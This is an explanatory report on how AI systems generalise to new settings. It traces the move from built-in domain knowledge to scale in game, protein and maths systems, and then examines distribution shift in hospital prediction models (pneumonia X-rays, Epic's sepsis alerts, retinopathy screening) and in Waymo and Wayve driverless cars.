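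Building a true fact into a network can also make it perform worse. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, and some researchers designed filters that treat them all alike. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), such filters may help small networks but make larger ones play worse, because they prevent the intermediate layers from identifying particular asymmetric patterns.

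Researchers have also tried dropping convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Each patch can draw on every other patch, and the model learns from data which ones matter. With too little training data it generalised poorly, which the paper attributes to the lack of convolution's built-in assumptions, or inductive bias. After pretraining on very large image collections, it approached or beat the best results on several benchmarks, and the paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

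That conclusion is a little too strong, because *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) cites later work in which convolutional networks reached similar accuracy once researchers updated their training procedures. A large enough dataset can therefore replace the assumption, but the assumption does little harm on photographs.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Google DeepMind removed special-purpose parts step by step over four game-playing programs. AlphaGo (2016) was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, and it needed a lot of Go-specific material. Its policy network, which proposes moves, first learned to predict the moves of strong players in 160,000 online games, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

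AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win, needed its own dataset. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on the human games memorised the results. The team therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game. During play, a tree search explored the moves that the policy network rated highly. It evaluated the positions it reached partly with the value network and partly with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played by a cruder policy based on small patterns and hand-written features.

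AlphaGo's networks received the board as 48 grids of numbers. Most of the grids restated the rules, but two gave the outcome of a ladder, a long forced chase that Go players learn to read ahead. The policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with all 48 grids and 55.7% with only the board and recent moves. It had therefore learned most of its skill from the games, although small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger. The value network was trained only on games in which White gets 7.5 points for moving second, so the developers had to adapt the rules of their handicap games to that number.

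| Program | Games | What the developers supplied for each game |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Rules, human games, ladder results, rollout features, symmetries |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Rules, symmetries, search settings tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | Rules, inputs and outputs shaped like the board, exploration noise scaled to the number of legal moves, a limit on game length |
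| MuZero (2019) | The same three and Atari games | A running copy of the game, its score and the moves available |

AlphaGo Zero combined the policy and value networks into one and learned entirely from self-play. A search picks moves for both sides, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the game's result. The better network then improves the next round of searches. AlphaGo Zero still used the symmetries of Go, training on eight rotated and reflected copies of each position.

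AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the Go board in training, but AlphaZero did not, because chess has no such symmetries. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40 at Go. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, it won 28 and drew 72. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that earlier successful programs were each built for a single game, and that AlphaZero was the first to be both general and strong.

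"General" here refers to AlphaZero's training method. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights, and the chess copy played 44 million games against itself. The shogi copy used nothing the chess copy had learned. Moving to a new game therefore took little of the engineers' time but a lot of computation. That computation was useful only because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, and nobody can do that for growing seasons on the second farm.

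MuZero no longer needed the rules of the game for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it turns the board or screen into an internal state, learns to predict what follows from each move, and uses those predictions to plan. It still had to play the real game during training to get the experience it learned from.

DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Earlier methods often needed new settings for each kind of task, because rewards and inputs differed widely in scale. DreamerV3 rescales them, so one configuration worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft.

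Each task still needed its own simulator, its own reward and a new agent trained from scratch. The Minecraft agent was the first to learn to find diamonds without any human examples. But its developers rewarded it for each of twelve milestones, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and made blocks break faster so that it would not have to learn to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. These choices required knowledge of Minecraft, although the learning algorithm itself contained none.

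### Proteins and olympiad problems

Protein folding lacks the simple rules and unlimited practice of board games. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, succeeded in predicting how a chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape, using an architecture built on knowledge of biology and geometry. For each protein, it looks up related proteins from other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together during evolution. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates each entry using a third amino acid, since the three distances between them have to form a possible triangle. A final module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. Rotating the whole protein does not affect the module's calculations, much as a convolutional filter applies the same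 calculation at every position in an image.

AlphaFold 3 (Abramson et al., 2024) also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. These are awkward to describe as rigid amino acids, so the developers replaced the final module and its built-in treatment of rotation with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The developers also made the comparison with related proteins a much smaller part of the network, but kept the table of pairs and its triangle updates.

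The developers used training data to replace some of the knowledge they had removed from the architecture. AlphaFold 3 learned about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. Its diffusion model also tended to generate neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, so the developers added training examples predicted by an earlier AlphaFold system, which showed those parts as loose ribbons. Both versions also depended on a public archive of protein structures that biologists had measured and deposited since the 1970s.

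Systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students, changed in a similar way within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two purpose-built systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry with a language model and a hand-built deduction engine. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Together the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

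At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both are language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner, but Google said it had trained its version of Gemini on extra theorem-proving data and given it a curated collection of good solutions and general hints on approaching olympiad problems.

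### A few general methods or many special tools?

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show that general methods which exploit more computation are eventually the most effective. He says that building in researchers' understanding of a domain helps at first but later holds back progress, until search and learning at a larger scale overtake that approach. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks researchers should stop building in even their ideas about space, objects and symmetries, though he acknowledges that the vision systems of 2019 still used convolution and certain invariances.

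Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn a related lesson two years earlier in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated domain knowledge and on components from many specialised companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without any of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and it was simpler than its predecessor. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that Hanson could still argue that the wider world contains many hard-to-learn facts.

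Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most software that does a broad range of work combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He therefore thought that one strong program built around a simple tool was little evidence about how simple a broadly capable system would be, and that the complexity of such systems themselves would be better evidence.

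On architecture, developments since then have mostly supported Sutton and Yudkowsky. Image models adopted the same kind of network as text models, AlphaFold 3 covered more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 with less built-in geometry, and general language models overtook the purpose-built olympiad systems. Goldblum and colleagues describe a wider shift from hand-designed features to a few kinds of neural network, and then largely to transformers. A single modern language model can translate, write code and prove theorems, which looks unlike the collection of separate specialised parts one would expect from Hanson's argument.

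Still, there are exceptions. AlphaFold 2 came out two years after Sutton's essay, and its built-in geometry was among the best ideas available for the next three years. That fits his claim that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but three years is a long time for drug designers. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its chess-specific search, and the program has won most of the major computer championships since. Transformers do only a bounded amount of computation on each input, and Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which these models failed on simple recursive problems or solved them with shortcuts.

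Language models also fit Sutton's argument imperfectly. They follow his advice about computation much more closely than his advice about human knowledge. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can" and objects to building in what people have already discovered, but these models start from a huge amount of human writing, which records those discoveries.

Hanson's argument holds up better for data than for network design. AlphaFold needed decades of laboratory measurements, and Gemini needed curated proofs. The AlphaGo line came to use rules and simulators instead of human games. These systems still needed domain knowledge, and in many cases specialists collected or wrote it for that domain. These cases are a weak test of either side's view of how fast a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world, because they concern how systems are built.

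Most specialisation has therefore moved from the architecture into the data and the training tasks, including the RL environments that AI companies now use. Choosing a design also takes less expertise than it did. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a developer could compare 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and estimate the winner's accuracy to within 3.4 points, with more than 99% probability. That guarantee covers only new data from the same domain, so it would not help the crop-disease company on its second farm.

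The company can now start from a pretrained transformer without changing its architecture. It still has to supply the photographs, labels and tests, and these matter more than before because a network with fewer built-in assumptions has to learn more from the data.

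## What happened when medical models were moved to new hospitals?

Medicine has the best records of how models perform in new settings, because medical researchers routinely test prediction models on patients from other hospitals. In the best-known cases, patients, equipment, diagnostic labels and clinic routines all changed, and only some of the resulting failures were statistical.

### An X-ray that gives away its hospital

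Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same convolutional network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. They measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

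| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other hospital, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much of it came from training elsewhere. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai, but even the model trained on NIH data reached only 0.750 there, so training elsewhere accounts for about 0.033 of the drop. The NIH model scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but 0.107 lower than the model trained on Mount Sinai data. In Indiana, both models' drops were within the range of chance, partly because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases.

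The model trained on both hospitals has the most misleading score. Its AUC was 0.931 on the two hospitals' X-rays combined, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the local model. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, with no information about their lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

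The network could easily have learned such a rule. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, it could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average.

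Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged this shortcut. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the two hospitals together and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the two hospitals is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

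Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. These differences are all forms of distribution shift. Still, of the three models, the one trained on data from both of the other hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. It could therefore still be the right model to use there, even though its score on data from the hospitals it was trained on overstated how well it would perform.

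### An alarm that learned from doctors

Some misleading cues work in every hospital, so external validation won't reveal them. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube. It would then do well on X-rays from any hospital that treats the condition, but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

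The first Epic Sepsis Model had a related problem. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

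In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. The model flagged a patient to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 2,552 cases.

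When Wong's team tested Epic's sepsis model at a new hospital, it also used a different definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong's team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis.

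It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall came from moving the model. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 patients at the same health system. When the researchers counted scores from every stage of the stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. The same model has scored both well below and slightly above Epic's own range at the same institution. The timing of the scores probably explains much of the difference, though perhaps not all, because the two studies covered different patients. Late in a stay, the record contains the tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they suspected sepsis, so a model that uses antibiotics as an input can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect it.

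The differences in patients and labels are statistical problems. The timing problem is different, because a model could predict doctors' suspicions perfectly at every hospital and still be of little use to the doctors.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

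### Dark rooms and slow connections in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, could decline to give an answer. The leaf classifiers lacked this safeguard, but it created other problems in Thai clinics.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' retinas and emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking pictures at a time to an ophthalmologist, who typically took another week or two to reply. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the whole wait could be up to ten weeks, which Google intended to cut to ten minutes.

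Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but the nurses often worked quickly and in bad light. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload each image to Google's model, and one nurse told Beede and colleagues that on a slow connection her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

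The darker images are a covariate shift, but the harm came from the rules for handling them rather than from wrong diagnoses. The system rejected images below a quality threshold, and patients whose images were rejected had to travel for a referral. Google's team therefore changed the referral rule, not the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patients' records, and referred only those who needed it. This took up specialists' scarce time, which the system was supposed to save.

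Google's system remained accurate in Thailand's national screening programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients there, apparently the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. For retinopathy that threatens sight, the system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases. Retina specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight, so a programme can refer many patients even when its model is accurate. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with its model worldwide.

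EyeArt, another eye-screening system, also kept its sensitivity at new sites. Retinal Physician reports that it was cleared for use in the US in 2020 with a sensitivity of 95.5%, and that researchers evaluated it on 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres, where it caught high-risk disease at a rate they considered safe. But it correctly ruled out referral for only 54% of the patients who did not need one, so human graders would still have had to check the rest.

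### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

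| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged encounters that had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The first model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second outperformed it at every site. The second model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from this study because the algorithm also changed and no site ran the new model untuned.

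Even after tuning, the sites needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column reflects how fast each hospital draws and processes blood, which affects how many patients the model can help. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each sepsis case that would begin within 12 hours.

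The AUCs in the table do not show that the model works better on a typical Cleveland patient than on a typical Michigan one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and sepsis was very rare among them. A hospital with many such visits can get a high AUC without ranking its sicker patients any better. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, half of all encounters lasted no more than about five hours.

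With the same patients and the same scores, Dutta and colleagues got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis, a spread almost as wide as the one between the four health systems. When they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. The revised model therefore still seems to get some of its accuracy from what doctors already suspect, although excluding scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the 0.89.

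### Should every hospital tune its own model?

One could conclude from this that a single verdict on a medical model makes no sense. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 article titled "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model". On this view, a hospital in Cleveland should give little weight to how a model performed in Michigan, and should instead test the model on its own patients and tune it until it works there.

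Local adjustment can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of data. Moving the alarm threshold is the simplest. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks, often by fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local cases:

log-odds(new risk) = *a* + *b* · log-odds(old risk)

As long as *b* is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Zech and colleagues found that the NIH model's predicted risks were badly off at Mount Sinai, and vice versa. Recalibration could fix much of that problem, but it could not have raised the NIH model's AUC of 0.695 at Mount Sinai. That takes further training, which can change how the model ranks patients.

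Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters, but the study did not test whether fewer would be enough. Image models may need less data. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, trained a network on 224,316 X-rays of adults, then fine-tuned it on a dataset of 4,172 X-rays to find pneumonia in children.

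Local testing can also miss problems. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model tuned at Mount Sinai could use the scanner as a cue, which would raise its score in tests on other Mount Sinai patients. The cue could fail as soon as the hospital bought new scanners. Zech and colleagues therefore recommend testing at a variety of other hospitals, even when a model will serve only one.

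A sepsis alarm can also inflate its measured accuracy, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis depends on those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went into use, which suggests that this effect was small at their sites.

Small hospitals would find local tuning hardest. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural hospitals in the United States. Together they had 11,215 encounters and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital sees about 12,000 encounters and 110 sepsis cases a year, and would need some 20 years to collect 250,000 encounters. If the alarm catches about 60% of cases, a year of data would let the hospital estimate that share to within nine percentage points either way.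 That could expose a model as bad as Epic's first one was at Michigan, but would rarely show which of two decent versions is better.

False alarms would probably also be a bigger burden at the two small hospitals. At one threshold, Dutta and colleagues had to evaluate about nine encounters to find each sepsis case, with sepsis in 2.9% of encounters. In the small hospitals, only 0.9% of encounters involved sepsis. If the model caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate, staff there would have to evaluate about 27 encounters to find each case. Somebody also has to match the model's inputs to the hospital's own records and keep checking the results. Even at Stanford, getting an eye-screening system through the health system's IT and cybersecurity took about a year, an ophthalmologist told KFF Health News.

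Small hospitals that belong to a large group can use the group's data. The copy that Mass General Brigham trained on patients from across its system had an AUC of 0.89 at the two small hospitals, the same as its overall AUC. An independent hospital of that size would have to share data with others or rely on a model tuned elsewhere, and it would have too few sepsis cases of its own to check the model closely.

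## What does it take to move a driverless car to a new city, or a robot to a new home?

Driverless cars face two kinds of unfamiliar situations. One is a new place, where the streets, signs and driving habits differ from those in the training data. The other is a rare event, such as a flood or a police officer directing traffic, which can happen in a city where the cars have driven for years. Companies now enter new cities much faster than they did at the start of the decade, but rare events caused most of the failures that American regulators acted on in 2025 and 2026.

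### Entering a new city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market for robotaxis, or driverless taxis. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes the procedure the company follows in every new city. Engineers compare the software's driving there with a proven baseline and look for anything peculiar to the city. If they find a problem, they refine the software, test the change in simulation and on real roads, and include it in a regular release. A hospital does something similar when it tunes a sepsis model on its own patients, but Waymo can also use a single release to apply what it learned in Miami to its cars in Phoenix.

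Waymo says that each new city needs fewer local refinements than the last, and its faster pace of launches fits that claim. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and served five cities by November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). A year later, it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). But launches also depend on permits, money and the supply of cars, and Waymo's description doesn't include how much local driving or engineering each city required.

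Part of the work in a new city is making a map. Waymo's cars use high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in much more detail than a navigation app does. The map leaves the car less to work out from its sensors, but somebody has to survey the streets and keep the map up to date. Waymo can also use the map to change how its cars behave without retraining them, for example by marking roads to avoid. The map is less useful when a road crew closes a lane overnight, because the car has to recognise the cones and signs from its sensors.

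Wayve, a British company, wants to avoid this local work. Its software is a single network that runs on the vehicle's own computer and sensors without relying on high-definition maps. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports the company's claim that 500 hours of American driving data brought the model close to its British performance in cities and on highways. The model had to learn American signs, right turns on red and freeway merging. Wayve collected the data over eight weeks, which one car could do by driving nine hours a day. The company also claims an eightfold improvement on a new type of vehicle after training on 100 hours of that vehicle's data. Neither claim comes with the underlying error rates, so it is hard to say how well the model drove before or after.

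Wayve (2026) makes the larger claim that one model drove zero-shot in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan in 2025. The company uses "zero-shot" to mean that it did not fine-tune the model for any of these cities. It had no earlier data from 219 of them, less than 10 kilometres of driving from another 260, and less than 100 kilometres from a further 81. A hundred kilometres is only a few hours of city driving, so counting these cities as zero-shot makes little difference. The model's training on data from over 70 countries matters more. A town in Bavaria is a small change for a model that has driven in Stuttgart, so 500 such cities amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests. Wayve's first move to the United States is a better guide to what a large change requires.

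Wayve's cars also had a person on board who could take over, which makes the test much weaker than driving without one. Suppose that once every 5,000 miles, on average, a car makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and the supervisor always catches it. A visitor who rides along for 100 miles has a 98% chance of seeing no such mistake. With the same software and no supervisors, a fleet driving two million miles a week would crash about 400 times a week. A supervised car also doesn't have to make some of the hardest decisions, such as whether to stop when it cannot tell what is happening, and where to wait for help.

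Wayve's test also involved a modest amount of driving by the standards of a robotaxi fleet. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports over 10,000 hours of supervised driving by the time the cars had visited 90 cities, which would be about 200,000 miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. Neither this announcement nor the later one gives the number of times supervisors took over. The results are good evidence that a model can handle ordinary traffic on streets it has never seen. Wayve's first consumer product, software planned for sale in 2027, needs this same ability because it will drive under the owner's supervision. The company's planned robotaxi service in London will be a much harder test.

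### Events too rare to test for

If an event happens on average once every *M* miles, the probability of meeting it at least once in a test of *m* miles is

1 − e^(−*m*/*M*)

A careful company can pass every test before launch and still find new failures every month in service, because rare events may not occur during testing. If a company drives a million miles in a new city before launch, it has a 9.5% chance of meeting an event that happens once every ten million miles. It would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance. Waymo's whole fleet was covering two million miles a week in 2025, according to federal figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, the fleet would meet the event about ten times a year.

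Waymo reported five such problems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses but set off again too early | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when they drive, with final remedy still in development |
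| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with final remedy still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Set off again before a police officer allowed it | New software by 6 November 2026 |

The vehicle count in a recall includes every car that runs the faulty software, even if it never made the mistake. Waymo usually delivers the fix remotely.

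NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo changed its maps the same day and restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather. Its cars were still entering flooded streets in May, when the company paused service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

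The April flood happened in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. San Antonio was one of the five cities Waymo had announced together the previous autumn. Moving to a new place can make a rare event more common, so the two kinds of novelty overlap. If the weather stayed dry, a company could compare ordinary driving in San Antonio with its baseline for months and learn nothing about floods.

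Freeways were a new domain for Waymo, even in cities where it already operated. It began taking passengers on them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

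NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo trained or adjusted the software to recognise these zones better, give them more weight and slow down when uncertain. It also arranged more help from remote staff. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 25 June.

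Eight more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, before the last three incidents (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings in Tiền Phong). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere.

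Waymo described 13 entries into construction zones over about 40 days in the spring, before the June software, and 11 entries into closed lanes over about 40 days in the autumn, after it. These counts do not show whether the rate fell, because the fleet had grown, the counts may not cover quite the same kinds of event, and the number of freeway miles is unknown. The autumn entries do show that fixing the known cases did not fix the whole category. Every closure combines cones, lorries, signs and lighting in its own way, so many construction zones look little like the ones that prompted the fix.

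California also cited a case from 6 November, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, where police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He argues that driving is as much about social interaction as about rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

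The recall over police hand signals involved a different weakness. In May 2026 a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and when it cleared, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. According to *Tiền Phong*, the software had recognised the order but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause.

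### An update that broke something else

The school-bus violations began with a software change, in cities that Waymo already served. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars were already designed to do this, and to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a bus was blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

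In effect, Waymo had created a distribution shift inside its own system when one component began sending different predictions to another, which had worked well only with the old ones. Broad tests of driving quality might easily miss such a fault, because it appears only when the car is waiting for a bus and predicts that the bus will move.

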